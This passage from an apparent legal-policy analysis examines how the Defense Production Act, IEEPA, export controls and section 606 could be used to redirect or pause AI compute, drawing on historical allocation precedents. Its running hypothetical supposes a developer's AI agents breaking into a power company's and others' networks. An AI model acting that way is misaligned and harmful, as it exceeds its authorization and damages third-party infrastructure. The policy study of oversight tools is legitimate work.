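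These rules date from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014), which carried out a 2009 instruction from Congress to publish standards for both powers. They restrict Commerce more than the statute does. Commerce may allocate only when rated orders cannot meet defense needs, or when relying on them would cause a severe and prolonged disruption to civilian supply. It must spread the burden equitably among suppliers, and it may not make anyone give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. Before allocating, it must write a plan that explains the shortage, states the quantities and duration, and assesses the effect on civilian buyers. Each allocation order must have specific start and end dates.

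Using allocation to control "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" requires an additional finding. The president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs without dislocating the civilian market enough to cause "appreciable hardship". Congress left this exception for severe shortages when it largely ended the president's control over civilian markets in 1953. President Trump made this finding for protective equipment, ventilators and other health resources in March 2020.

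The statute requires the scarcity finding only for control over general distribution, and a single order for 20,000 chips would not normally amount to such control. The Congressional Research Service, however, describes the finding as a condition for any use of Title I.

It is less clear whether the president would need the finding to ration rented computing time. In 1991 Congress added "services" to the allocation power but not to the civilian-market limit, which still covers only materials. A government lawyer could argue that a chip is a material but an hour of its use is a service, so no finding is needed. Relying on this argument would be risky, because customers would reply that rationing time on chips amounts to rationing the chips, and the 2020 order itself grouped "applicable services" with the medical materials it covered. The president should therefore make the finding if the facts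 support it.

### From disuse to the Sable order

The Institute for Law & AI wrote that no administration had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, perhaps partly because its legitimate scope was uncertain. Rozenshtein treats some pandemic orders on medical supplies as an exception. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, described the power's wording as the sort that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching," and Rozenshtein cites his finding that governments had barely used the power since the Korean War.

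The government began using the power again in 2026, in a dispute over oil. Sable Offshore, a Texas company, owned a California pipeline that had been shut since it burst in 2015, and state regulators were blocking a restart. On March 13 the energy secretary signed the Department of Energy's *Pipeline Capacity Prioritization and Allocation Order* (2026), which relied on both Title I powers. It required Sable to begin carrying oil immediately, including under future contracts, and to report the volumes every month. Ten days earlier the Justice Department had advised in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Preemptive Effect of Defense Production Act Order on State Law* (2026) that such an order could override state law.

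In August a federal judge, Stephen Wilson, held that the order overrode state laws that conflicted with running the pipeline, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge allows controversial oil company to continue pumping, strips California of oversight* (2026). He also rejected California's argument that the government had not given enough facts to justify using the act, as the Santa Barbara Independent's *Trump White House Trumps State of California in Fight over Sable Offshore* (2026) reported. The ruling would help the government if its order for compute conflicted with a state law, or if a developer disputed its judgment of how serious an AI incident was.

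The Sable ruling would help the government much less against a developer that did not want to comply. Sable asked for its order in December 2025, so the judge did not have to decide how far the government can compel an unwilling company. The order also relied partly on section 101(c), which covers only energy supplies, and it required the company to produce more rather than less.

The order is contested even on its own facts. In *Trump expands federal power over energy production as Sable pipeline fight continues*, Fernandez (2026) reports that Linda Krop, a lawyer for an environmental group fighting the project, said Sable had no defense contracts and was producing nothing, so "there was nothing to prioritize". Krop also told the Los Angeles Times that another federal judge had recently read the act more narrowly in a related case. An appeal seems likely.

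### Reserving 20,000 chips for 30 days

Suppose the government needs the 20,000 chips for 30 days of defensive work. Homeland Security could send the cloud provider a DO order under program N7, stating the start and end dates, the work to be done and a six-hour deadline to respond. The provider could hardly claim that it does not perform the service. Its better objections would be factual, such as that it has fewer suitable chips than the government thinks or that the work does not need so many.

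The order would cover

20,000 chips × 24 hours × 30 days = 14.4 million chip-hours.

The government would therefore owe $14.4 million for each dollar of the provider's hourly price per chip, or $43.2 million at an illustrative price of $3. Title I lets an agency put its order ahead of others but does not fund it, so the agency would also need money that Congress had made available for such work.

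If the provider took all 20,000 chips from the developer's 100,000-chip training run, the run would continue on the remaining 80,000. It would do 24 days' work in 30 days, so it would finish about six days late.

If the government wanted the chips held ready in case the agents struck again, it would need a set-aside, which is a form of allocation. Commerce would have to write a plan and show that rated orders could not meet the need or would disrupt civilian supply too much. It would be quicker to place a rated order for the chips the government can use now, and another when more work arrives.

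### Supplying chips only on safety terms

A more ambitious government might restrict chips to developers that report incidents, secure their model weights and test their models before release. The Institute for Law & AI describes two versions of this idea. Commerce could allocate scarce chips to companies that meet its licensing requirements, or it could order companies that do not meet them to prioritize work other than developing dangerous models. The Institute considers both versions unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely.

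The government's best argument is that section 101 lets the president allocate materials "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense, which includes protecting critical infrastructure. If a developer's agents have broken into a power company's network, it seems reasonable to say that giving that developer another 100,000 chips without conditions would harm the national defense.

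But a nationwide rule about who may buy chips controls their general distribution in the civilian market, so the president would have to make the scarcity finding. That finding concerns whether the government can get enough of the material for defense. If the government could easily obtain all the chips it needed, the finding would fail, however dangerous the developer was. Even if chips were short, a developer could object that denying it chips would not help the defense supply unless those chips went to defense work instead.

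In a severe shortage, Commerce might have to divide the remaining chips among civilian developers. Using safety as one of several criteria for choosing between them would be easier to defend than using a shortage as a reason to set up a licensing system. The rules on spreading the burden equitably would still apply, and the pending bill to renew the act would confine this kind of control to declared emergencies.

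### Ordering a training run to stop

The regulation appears at first to authorize a pause. A directive can "prohibit the use of selected materials, services, or facilities", and a data center is a facility. An allotment can cap how much of a service goes to a specific use, and a government lawyer might argue that the cap could be zero.

But both are types of allocation order, so the conditions for allocation apply. Commerce would need to point to a shortage that stopping the run would relieve. It could do that if it stopped the run so that all 100,000 chips could be used to defend networks. But if its reason was that the new model might be dangerous, the chips would sit idle and no defense program would benefit. An order that lasted until the developer proved the model safe would also lack the required end date, and an order aimed at one developer would be hard to describe as equitable.

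The government could try to drop the conditions by amending the regulation, since most of them are not in the statute. It would then have to persuade a court that "allocating" a facility can include forbidding its owner to use it when nobody else needs it. The statute's broad phrase "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" supports that reading. The developer would answer that those words describe how to allocate and do not turn every prohibition into an allocation. It would add that recent administrations have used Title I to get more goods made. The Institute for Law & AI observes that even in the pandemic the government used priorities to stimulate production, rather than to prevent or regulate it.

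The developer's argument is probably stronger. The order for 20,000 chips is for a product the supplier already sells, to be used for defense, so it is close to the ordinary use of the priorities power. Safety terms for chip buyers stretch the allocation power but at least concern who gets a scarce good. A pause on safety grounds does not supply anything to anyone, so the major questions doctrine would count most heavily against it. Under that doctrine, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a matter of vast importance.

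The rule against ordering more than the buyer needs would keep an official from pausing training indirectly by ordering every chip the developer uses. If the developer uses 100,000 chips and the defensive work needs 20,000, the developer can keep training the model on the other 80,000.

### The threat against Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic, the frontier developer that makes the Claude models. The usage policy in Anthropic's Pentagon contract ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had directed that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until that Friday to agree.

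The Pentagon said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance or for weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the Associated Press. Besides threatening to invoke the DPA, officials threatened to end Anthropic's contract and to label the company a supply chain risk. By Thursday they seemed to be dropping the DPA option, as the department's chief spokesman repeated only the other two threats that day.

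No court therefore considered whether such an order would be lawful. Rozenshtein argues that the answer depends on whether the government demanded the existing model on new contract terms or demanded that Anthropic retrain the model to remove its safety restrictions.

On the first demand, the government could say that it wanted the same product, since the model's weights and abilities would not change. The allocation power also expressly covers the conditions on which a service is supplied. Anthropic could reply that its usage restrictions are part of the service it sells, and that it offers nobody an unrestricted Claude. The regulation would support that reply, because a supplier may reject an order for a service it does not perform, or from a buyer that will not accept its regular terms, unless Commerce directs otherwise. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought neither side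 had a "slam dunk", and Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation language arguably favors the government.

Retraining looks much more like making a new product. The government's best textual argument is that the act's definition of "services" includes the development of a critical technology item, which could describe retraining. Agencies including Homeland Security have also taken the view that the act can require companies to accept contracts for things they do not ordinarily make. Baker disagrees, arguing that Congress would have had to state such a power clearly and did not.

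The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request, ruling that Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which fills gaps in court procedure, whereas the DPA expressly lets the president compel companies, so the government would start from a stronger position than the FBI did. Anthropic could also argue that its choices in training a model are expression and that forced retraining would therefore violate the First Amendment. The courts have not settled that question.

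Rozenshtein's distinction also matters when a government wants more safety rather than less. In the running example, officials might order the developer to retrain its model so that it stops breaking into other people's networks. The developer could then raise the same objection that Anthropic could have raised, because the order would be for a product it does not yet make. An order for access to the current model, to help find the flaws it exploited, would be much safer legally.

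If the Pentagon had issued an order, Anthropic would probably have complied under protest, because refusal risks criminal penalties, and asked a court within days to suspend the order. Rozenshtein suggests that a credible threat might have been enough to change the company's behavior, without Hegseth having to win in court.

### The report about Nvidia's board

If the reporting is right, a later episode would have taken the act further from its purpose. The Washington Post reported on November 26, 2026, that Pentagon leaders, including Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, had considered using the DPA to press the board of the chip designer Nvidia to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive. The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* relayed the account. Huang did get his job back. A Pentagon official denied the account, telling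 the Washington Post that neither Hegseth, Feinberg nor the under secretary had made any such proposal.

The act gives the president no power to choose a company's executives. But an administration official told the Washington Post that the government could use the act to make Nvidia shift production to less profitable military projects. By itself, a rated order for chips is among the most ordinary uses of Title I. Nvidia could object that the government did not need the chips and only wanted to punish the board, but it would have to keep filling the order until Commerce or a court agreed.

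## How governments controlled scarce goods in past emergencies

Title I of the DPA repeats some key wording from a 1942 law, which let President Roosevelt allocate scarce materials and facilities "in such manner, upon such conditions and to such extent" as he considered necessary. American officials have used that language, or laws like it, to control steel, fuel, natural gas and medical supplies. Most of these controls were meant to increase supply or distribute it, but a wartime order that closed the gold mines was closer to a pause in AI training.

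### Priority ratings and the Controlled Materials Plan

Roosevelt gave his priority and allocation powers to the War Production Board (WPB) in early 1942. Its chairman, Donald Nelson, made the decisions, and the board only advised him.

Nelson inherited a system of priority ratings much like today's rated orders. Government offices graded contracts by their importance to the war, and manufacturers had to fill the higher grades first. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes how the system failed. Officials could avoid blame for delays by giving every contract the top grade, A-1, and contractors rated their subcontracts just as generously. Nobody kept the number of top ratings in line with the supply of metal, so a rating became little more than a "hunting license" for metal. Officials split A-1 into ten grades and later added new grades above it. Meanwhile, Nelson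 had let the armed services keep placing their own orders, and in six months they signed more than $100 billion of contracts, more than the economy had ever produced in a year.

The first replacement required some 30,000 metalworking plants to report their orders, ratings and stocks, so that the WPB could decide what each plant might buy. The WPB did not have the staff to do this. Its next attempt, the Controlled Materials Plan of November 1942, covered only steel, copper and aluminum, and worked in five steps:

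1. Each "claimant agency", such as the Navy or the office for civilian supplies, reported how much of each metal its programs needed.
2. The WPB compared the total with the expected supply and gave each agency a share.
3. The agency cut its programs to fit and divided its share among its main contractors.
4. Contractors passed numbered allotments down to their subcontractors, who sent them to the mills with their orders.
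5. The mills filled those orders and reported their shipments to the WPB.

The number of claimant agencies grew from seven at first to fourteen by August 1943, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943). Firms that sold to many kinds of customers applied directly to the War Production Board. Cheating carried a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, which is still the maximum penalty for disobeying an order under Title I of the Defense Production Act.

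The agencies exaggerated their needs because they expected cuts. For the last quarter of 1943 they asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, 27.5% more than the expected supply. The War Production Board (WPB) allotted 16.9 million, about 10% more than the expected supply. In the previous quarter the agencies had passed on only 93% of their carbon steel to contractors, which suggests that they had not needed all of it.

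Landon-Lane and Rockoff think the plan came too late to rescue war production, although many historians have credited it with doing so. When the plan became compulsory in July 1943, munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak. Their statistical tests date the main acceleration to January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor. The plan may have had some effect before it was compulsory, since agencies knew that cuts were coming, and ammunition output did speed up in February 1943. Hiring experienced staff seems to have caused much of the plan's delay.

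The WPB closed in November 1945. The government revived the plan in 1951, during the Korean War, under the authority of the new DPA. Time reported that the plan would tightly control the three metals in defense production and leave civilian producers to compete for the rest.

### Oil allocation after the 1973 embargo

Congress passed the Emergency Petroleum Allocation Act in November 1973, weeks after Arab producers began an oil embargo against the United States. The Federal Energy Office, and then its successor, the Federal Energy Administration, used the act to control the distribution and price of oil.

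The rules, issued in January 1974, tied each customer's share to past purchases. For gasoline, this meant purchases in the same month of 1972. A business that had not existed then could ask the government to assign it a supplier, and one that had grown could apply for a larger share. States also controlled a "set-aside" of 3% of gasoline and 4% of diesel and heating oil for hardship cases. They allocated about 1.85 billion gallons of gasoline from the set-aside between March and November 1974, according to Congress's auditors (GAO 1975). A companion law (U.S. Code) provided for energy reports to the administrator at least every 90 days.

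Gasoline was about 9% short nationally in February 1974, but the shortage varied widely by state. In a survey of filling stations from that month, used in *Chaos and Misallocation under Price Controls* (Albrecht, Tabarrok and Whitmeyer, 2026), more than 90% of stations in Connecticut and Massachusetts had run out or were limiting purchases. In Idaho, Montana, Utah, Hawaii and Wyoming, no stations had run out or were limiting purchases.

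They argue that price controls removed the reason to move fuel to where people needed it most. If a gallon earns the same everywhere, suppliers send it wherever delivery is cheaper, so a small difference in delivery cost can leave one market full and another empty. They estimate that sending fuel to the wrong places cost between 1.1 and 8.8 times as much as the overall shortfall did. The range is wide because nobody observed what drivers in the worst-hit states would have paid.

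The allocation program may have caused some of this disorder, although Albrecht and colleagues treat it as a response. The survey came after the allocation rules took effect, and shares based on 1972 could have sent fuel to the wrong places. Still, fuel distributors at the time asked the government to keep the program for as long as price controls lasted. Officials certainly made some mistakes in running it. They gave oil production priority but at first gave none to the plastics industry, which made pipe for oil wells, and the resulting pipe shortage held up drilling and production.

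The program was also poorly run. GAO visited six states and found that they were releasing set-aside fuel for reasons such as "Need gas for festival." In one state, a single company received 63% of the propane set-aside over eight months. Federal officials were unsure whether they had the authority to investigate.

The controls lasted long after the embargo ended in March 1974. In late 1974 Congress extended the act by six months, to August 1975, and further extensions followed. According to GAO's *Federal Regulation of Propane and Naphtha* (1978), the propane shortage never became as bad as the rule-writers had expected, but the controls on propane stayed in place, and many companies ignored them. Verleger (1979) found that the price and allocation rules made it profitable to withhold gasoline from the market during the next oil shock. President Reagan ended most of the controls by executive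 order in January 1981 and let a few programs run until March 31 (*After the EPAA*, 1981). Later that year GAO's *The United States Remains Unprepared for Oil Import Disruptions* concluded that, apart from its growing oil reserve, the country was no better prepared than in 1973.

### California's gas and power in 2001

In the winter of 2000–01, wholesale energy prices in California rose far above what the state let its utilities charge. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) was running out of money, and gas suppliers threatened to stop deliveries because they doubted that it would pay. On January 19, 2001, President Clinton invoked the Defense Production Act (DPA) and a natural gas law, and his energy secretary ordered suppliers to keep selling to PG&E. Since December, the secretary had also been using section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act to make generators sell electricity to the state's grid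 operator when it certified that it could not buy enough in the market.

The Bush administration extended both the gas and the power orders to February 7 and then let them lapse. By then the state had begun to buy power itself. When the power orders lapsed, the grid operator had to sue several generators to keep them selling. No court appears to have ruled on the gas orders.

The closest parallel for compute would be an order requiring a cloud provider to keep serving a hospital or a security company that had fallen behind on its bills. The California example suggests that such an order could be short. But the DPA has a special provision for energy supplies, so the precedent offers less support for an order about chips.

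### Ventilators, masks and vaccine supplies

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used Title I mostly to buy things. On March 27, 2020, President Trump directed his health secretary to make General Motors accept ventilator contracts. GM then received a $489 million rated contract for 30,000 ventilators by the end of August, and delivered them. It is unclear how much the order helped, because GM and Ventec, a ventilator maker, had already begun preparing a factory.

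A second rated contract, with Philips, went less well. The priority rating put the government ahead of other buyers but did not get it a good price. The contract covered 43,000 ventilators for $647 million, or about $15,000 each. In July, investigators for a House subcommittee concluded that the government had overpaid by as much as $500 million, since an earlier contract had priced a similar model at about $3,300. The health department cancelled the rest of the order after about 12,300 machines.

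For masks, the government combined purchases with restrictions. In April 2020, the manufacturer 3M agreed to import 166.5 million respirators over three months. That month the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) also barred exports of certain masks, respirators and gloves without its approval. Customs officers held shipments while FEMA decided whether to buy the goods or allow their export. FEMA's rule cited the little-used allocation power. It stopped companies from exporting their own goods, which was otherwise lawful, although its purpose was to keep those goods for American hospitals.

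By December 2020 officials had rated 18 supply contracts for vaccine companies. The ratings shifted some of the shortage to foreign manufacturers, who complained that they could not get American filters and bags. In June 2021 the Biden administration removed the ratings for three vaccines that were not yet in use in the United States.

Congress also provided $1 billion for DPA activities in the CARES Act, a pandemic relief law of March 2020, and $10 billion in another relief law in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service. GAO reported in a December 2021 review, cited by Taxpayers for Common Sense, that agencies were still taking steps to improve their future use of the DPA.

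### What carries over to compute

Compute is easier to track than steel or gasoline. Cloud providers bill by the chip-hour, so they already record what each customer used. A few companies own most of the chips that frontier developers use, so the government could track that use with a dozen or so responses. The War Production Board tried to collect similar information from 30,000 plants.

But a meter only measures use, so it cannot show whether agencies are exaggerating their needs, as the wartime agencies did. Federal agencies competing for chips would have the same incentive to exaggerate. Suppose five of them each place a rated order for 20,000 chips with a provider that has 60,000 suitable ones. The provider can fill only three of the orders, and unless someone steps in, it will fill the first three it received. The WPB's experience suggests that one office should add up the requests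 before anyone issues a rating.

Dividing chips according to past use would work badly in an industry that grows this fast. Suppose two developers each used 50,000 chips in the base month, and one has since grown to 100,000, so together they now use 150,000. A 9% shortfall would leave 136,500, and a split by past use would give each developer 68,250. The one that grew would lose almost a third of its chips, while the other would receive 18,250 more than it was using.

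The government could at least correct such a mistake quickly, because a provider can often reassign chips within hours, though security checks and moving data may take longer. If the government took 20,000 chips, the price of the remaining ones could also rise, so that they went to the customers who valued them most. A price freeze would prevent this, but the DPA no longer lets the government control prices.

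Nobody can store an unused chip-hour. This makes it harder to hold back supply as Verleger described, although a company could still reserve chips and leave them idle. It also makes reserves wasteful, because unused gasoline in a state's set-aside was still there at the end of the month, but 20,000 chips held ready for the government would lose 480,000 chip-hours every idle day. A set-aside order should therefore let the provider use the chips for work that it can interrupt when the government needs them.

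Temporary controls also tend to stay in force after the reasons for them are gone, as the propane rules did, so officials should have to justify extending an allocation order past its end date.

### The order that closed the gold mines

On October 8, 1942, the War Production Board (WPB) issued Limitation Order L-208, which required the operators of "nonessential" gold mines to close them. They had to stop breaking new ore within seven days and stop almost all operations within 60. The order exempted small mines and let owners do enough work to keep the rest safe and in repair. Operators had to keep records for two years and file whatever reports the WPB prescribed. Later, they also had to list their machinery and say which items they would sell or rent. An owner who faced "exceptional and unreasonable hardship" could appeal by letter.

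When the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court in 1958, Justice Harlan wrote in dissent that L-208 was the only order of the war that by its terms shut down a lawful and productive industry. The WPB also banned the manufacture of goods such as passenger cars and bicycles, but those factories could make something else.

The stated purpose of the War Production Board (WPB) order closing gold mines was to save scarce equipment. In *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States* (1956), the Court of Claims found that earlier orders had already cut the mines off from new equipment, and that the real aim was to move miners into copper and other essential mines. The WPB had no power to order them there, and its own mining experts correctly warned that few would go. No more than 100 gold miners spent a year or more in other mines. Homestake, the largest gold producer, sent 51 workers to a molybdenum mine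 in Colorado, and six of them stayed a year. The WPB still kept the order in force until June 30, 1945.

The mine owners sued for compensation and eventually lost. Their case is relevant to a pause in training mainly because it raised the question of whether a power to "allocate" includes a power to close. The Court of Claims thought that forbidding owners to use their own equipment was not allocation, because nobody else received the equipment. Chief Judge Jones, who dissented in the government's favor, conceded that the statute did not authorize the instruction to close. But he thought the ban on using scarce materials was valid, and that the ban would have shut the mines even without that instruction. The Supreme Court's majority accepted the whole order as a reasonable way to conserve equipment and free miners for more essential work, without dwelling on the word "allocate".

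A government lawyer defending a pause would rely on that decision because the wording of the 1942 law is so close to that of Title I. The lawyer could add that a pause is milder than L-208. A gold mine can only mine gold, whereas the developer could use its 100,000 chips for other work during the pause, much as a car factory could switch to making tanks.

The developer answers that the WPB closed the mines to free resources the war effort lacked. L-208 would therefore be a helpful precedent for a pause that freed chips to defend networks. It would be a better precedent than its results suggest, because operators can assign chips to the work that needs them, while the miners did not go where they were needed. It would give little support to a pause ordered only because the new model might be dangerous.

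## Restricting foreign transactions, exports, networks and power

Title I is a weak basis for a pause because allocation is supposed to move a resource to someone who needs it. Several other statutes let the government prohibit, close or disconnect things outright, but none covers computing as such. They apply to foreign interests, exports, communications facilities and the supply of electricity, and the developer in the running example is an American company training a model in American data centers.

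### IEEPA and the foreign interest

IEEPA requires a foreign threat and lets the president control only property in which a foreign country or national "has any interest".

Where both exist, the act lets the president "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" certain financial transactions. As quoted in the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), it also lets him investigate, block, regulate, direct and compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit almost anything people do with property, including using, transferring, importing or exporting it. He can also make anyone keep records of those dealings and report on them under oath. A willful violation carries up to 20 years in prison, compared with one year under the DPA.

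The running example involves neither a foreign threat nor a foreign interest. If a foreign government were behind the agents, the president could freeze its assets, forbid American cloud providers to rent chips to it, and demand records of what it had already rented. The president still could not easily stop the developer's own training run, because the chips and the new model belong to Americans. The government might argue that foreign funds have an interest in the developer's property because they hold shares in the company. The developer would reply that shareholders own shares rather than chips, and that the government's reading would extend IEEPA to nearly every large company in the country.

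The president may not use IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of informational materials in any format. Congress added this exception in 1988 and widened it in 1994. In 2020 two federal judges relied on it when they blocked Trump administration restrictions on TikTok, some of which would have barred American companies from hosting the app or carrying its traffic. An order against a foreign company's chatbot would face the same argument.

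Model weights are harder to classify. They are a file, which favors applying the exception, but people use the file to run a system, not to read it. The exception also does not cover exports that the government controls for nonproliferation or counterterrorism, which might include a model that could help someone make a pathogen. Computing time is not information on any ordinary reading, so an order limited to chip rentals would avoid most of this dispute.

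### The tariff ruling

In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used IEEPA to impose tariffs, including a duty of at least 10% on imports from all trading partners. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the act does not authorize tariffs.

The government had relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart in IEEPA. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that a power to regulate does not ordinarily include a power to tax. When Congress delegates its tariff power, it expressly mentions duties and limits them. If "regulate" included taxing, IEEPA would also let the president tax exports, which the Constitution forbids. In almost fifty years, no president had found a power to raise revenue in the act.

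Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine and refused to exempt emergency statutes from it. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought the ordinary tools for reading a statute were enough. Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh dissented. A government lawyer defending an order on compute would therefore point out that the passage least favorable to emergency powers had only three votes.

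The ruling would most clearly threaten a charge on computing. If the president charged foreign companies a fee for each chip-hour to discourage them from training large models on American chips, a court would probably treat the fee as a tax. An outright ban would be legally safer, because the act lists "prohibit" among the president's powers and presidents have often used that power. The Supreme Court cited a 2001 order that blocked diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone as an ordinary use of the act, and it declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports.

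Using IEEPA against the developer's own run because of a foreign shareholding would be much riskier. Like the tariffs, it would be a new use of an old statute, with very large economic stakes. The majority also said that if "regulate" were as broad as the dissenters suggested, the other eight verbs would be "wasted ink". Judges who read the list that way are unlikely to find a general power over domestic industry in it.

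An unlawful order can stay in force for a long time. Two courts had ruled against the tariffs by the end of May 2025, but the Congressional Research Service notes that those rulings were on hold until the Supreme Court decided, so the tariffs remained for almost nine more months. If judges also suspended rulings against a 30-day compute order, the order would expire long before the developer's win took effect.

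### Identifying foreign cloud customers

The government came closest to using IEEPA to regulate compute through an emergency that President Obama declared in April 2015 in response to malicious cyber activity from abroad. At first, the emergency served mainly to freeze hackers' assets. In a January 2021 order, President Trump relied on it to direct the Department of Commerce to write rules on the foreign customers of American cloud providers. Executive Order 14110 required the rules to cover AI training as well in 2023, and Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* (2024) traces the resulting proposed rules to both orders.

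Commerce published the proposal on January 29, 2024. Cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify their foreign customers' identities and report when a foreign customer used their services for large AI training runs, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). The commerce secretary could also have imposed prohibitions or conditions on customers from certain foreign jurisdictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security compared the identity checks to "know your customer" rules in other industries, the best known being banking.

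The reporting duty applied to large models whose capabilities could be used for malicious cyber activity, and the secretary was to set the technical thresholds later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that this definition could capture every sufficiently large model.

Commerce does not appear to have finalized the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a database entry whose text dates from March 2025, lists it as proposed only. The revocation of Executive Order 14110 removed the instruction behind the training reports but did not affect the 2021 order on identity checks. In a crisis, Commerce could therefore revive the identity checks from an existing draft, but it would be wise to get a new instruction from the president before reviving the training reports.

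Even a final rule would not have helped in the running example. The cloud provider's customer is American, so the provider would have had nothing to report. The rule would matter if someone had stolen the model and was renting chips through a foreign shell company to run it.

### Letters and licenses for exports

BIS also administers export controls, and it defines "export" broadly. The Institute for Law & AI explains that showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States, or posting non-public data on the internet, can count as an export. A developer with foreign engineers could therefore need export licenses even if it sends nothing abroad.

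BIS can impose a license requirement within a day, without first publishing a rule, by sending a company an "is informed" letter that specifies the kind of transaction covered. Nvidia disclosed in August 2022 that the government had told it that, effective immediately, it would need licenses to export its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia.

BIS could in principle use a similar letter to tell the developer not to send the new model's weights to a data center abroad. It would have to tie the letter to a risk its regulations cover, such as foreign military use or the making of chemical or biological weapons, and break-ins by runaway agents do not obviously qualify. The letter also would not stop the training run, since the developer could finish the model domestically.

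BIS briefly had a control written for model weights. In January 2025 it announced a license requirement for exporting the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) describes. BIS would have denied licenses by default for most countries outside a group of close allies. The control would have covered the developer's new model. But BIS said in May 2025 that it would abandon the framework, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

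That control covered only closed models, partly because export regulations generally do not apply to software published without restrictions on further distribution. Once a developer has released a model's weights openly, a license requirement comes too late. A developer that expected a letter from BIS could escape the requirement by publishing the weights first, so an official worried about the weights should send the letter before announcing any policy.

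### Remote access to chips

Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips could rent time on them in other countries, and data centers in Southeast Asia grew to meet the demand. On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security published a rule to stop companies from getting around the export restrictions this way.

An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data center that gives too much computing power to companies based in China, Russia, Iran or some 20 other places. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. If the chips in the running example reach their theoretical maximum of 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit values, each one scores

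2,500 × 16 = 40,000,

so 300 of them reach the limit. With Nvidia's older H100 chips it takes 758 to exceed it, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

The rule counts linked data centers together, so an operator could not avoid it by spreading chips over four sites, as it could have done with the cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110. Sellers must also find out who their customers' customers are. If a data center refuses to provide that information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt.

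The rule can also cover chips already abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator that begins to serve Chinese companies above the limit must get permission. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), operators already doing so when the rule took effect have 90 days to obtain a license, and the rule also covers training models that someone else will supply to those companies.

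BIS's authority to do all of this is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access, but Congress has not enacted it. A challenger would argue that BIS asked for the power, failed to get it and used it anyway. BIS can answer that the license requirement applies to the chips, which it plainly may control. It also maintains that its rules have barred some of these arrangements since 2023.

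The rule does not cover the developer's data centers because nobody has exported the chips in them. Its text would not cover even a Chinese company that rented chips in Ohio. An official drafting a domestic order could still borrow from the rule, especially its method of adding up compute across linked sites and its requirement that sellers check on users, but would need another statute to authorize the order.

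### Closing communications facilities

Section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closer than any other American law to letting the president switch off a network. Under section 606(c), a president who has proclaimed an emergency may close radio stations, remove their equipment, or put them under the control of a government department. The president may do the same with any device that can emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Section 606(d) gives the president similar powers over wire communication facilities, but only during a war or threat of war. If the government takes over a facility, it owes the owner just compensation.

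A data center is full of equipment that emits radiation in the range the statute covers. A processor running at two billion cycles a second, for example, gives off faint radio signals at around two gigahertz. Section 606(c) would cover every computer in the country without its wording about navigation, a purpose AI chips do not serve. Congress added that wording in 1951, when it feared that enemy bombers would follow radio signals to American cities.

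The government might also try another clause of section 606(c), which lets the president suspend or amend the Federal Communications Commission's rules for devices that emit radiation and does not mention navigation. The commission has rules on radio interference from computers. But section 606 forbids the president to make any amendment that the commission could not lawfully make itself, and the commission has no general authority over what people use computers to calculate.

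Section 606(d) fits the technology better. The fiber cables that connect a data center to the internet carry communications by wire, and closing them would cut the agents off from other organisations' networks. The lawyer might add that the 100,000 chips in a training run constantly exchange data over cables, which would make the cluster's internal network a wire facility too. A court would probably reject that argument, because it would make any two connected computers a communications facility. The larger obstacle is that section 606(d) requires a war or a threat of war, and it would be hard to show that mistakes by an American company's software amount to either.

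President Roosevelt used section 606 in December 1941 to let a wartime board close or take over radio stations. No president has used it against a computer network, so no court has decided how it applies to one. The Institute for Law & AI places section 606(c) among the "somewhat less promising" authorities for overseeing AI. That seems right for the radio power but a little harsh for the wire power in a real war.

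### Cutting or redirecting electricity

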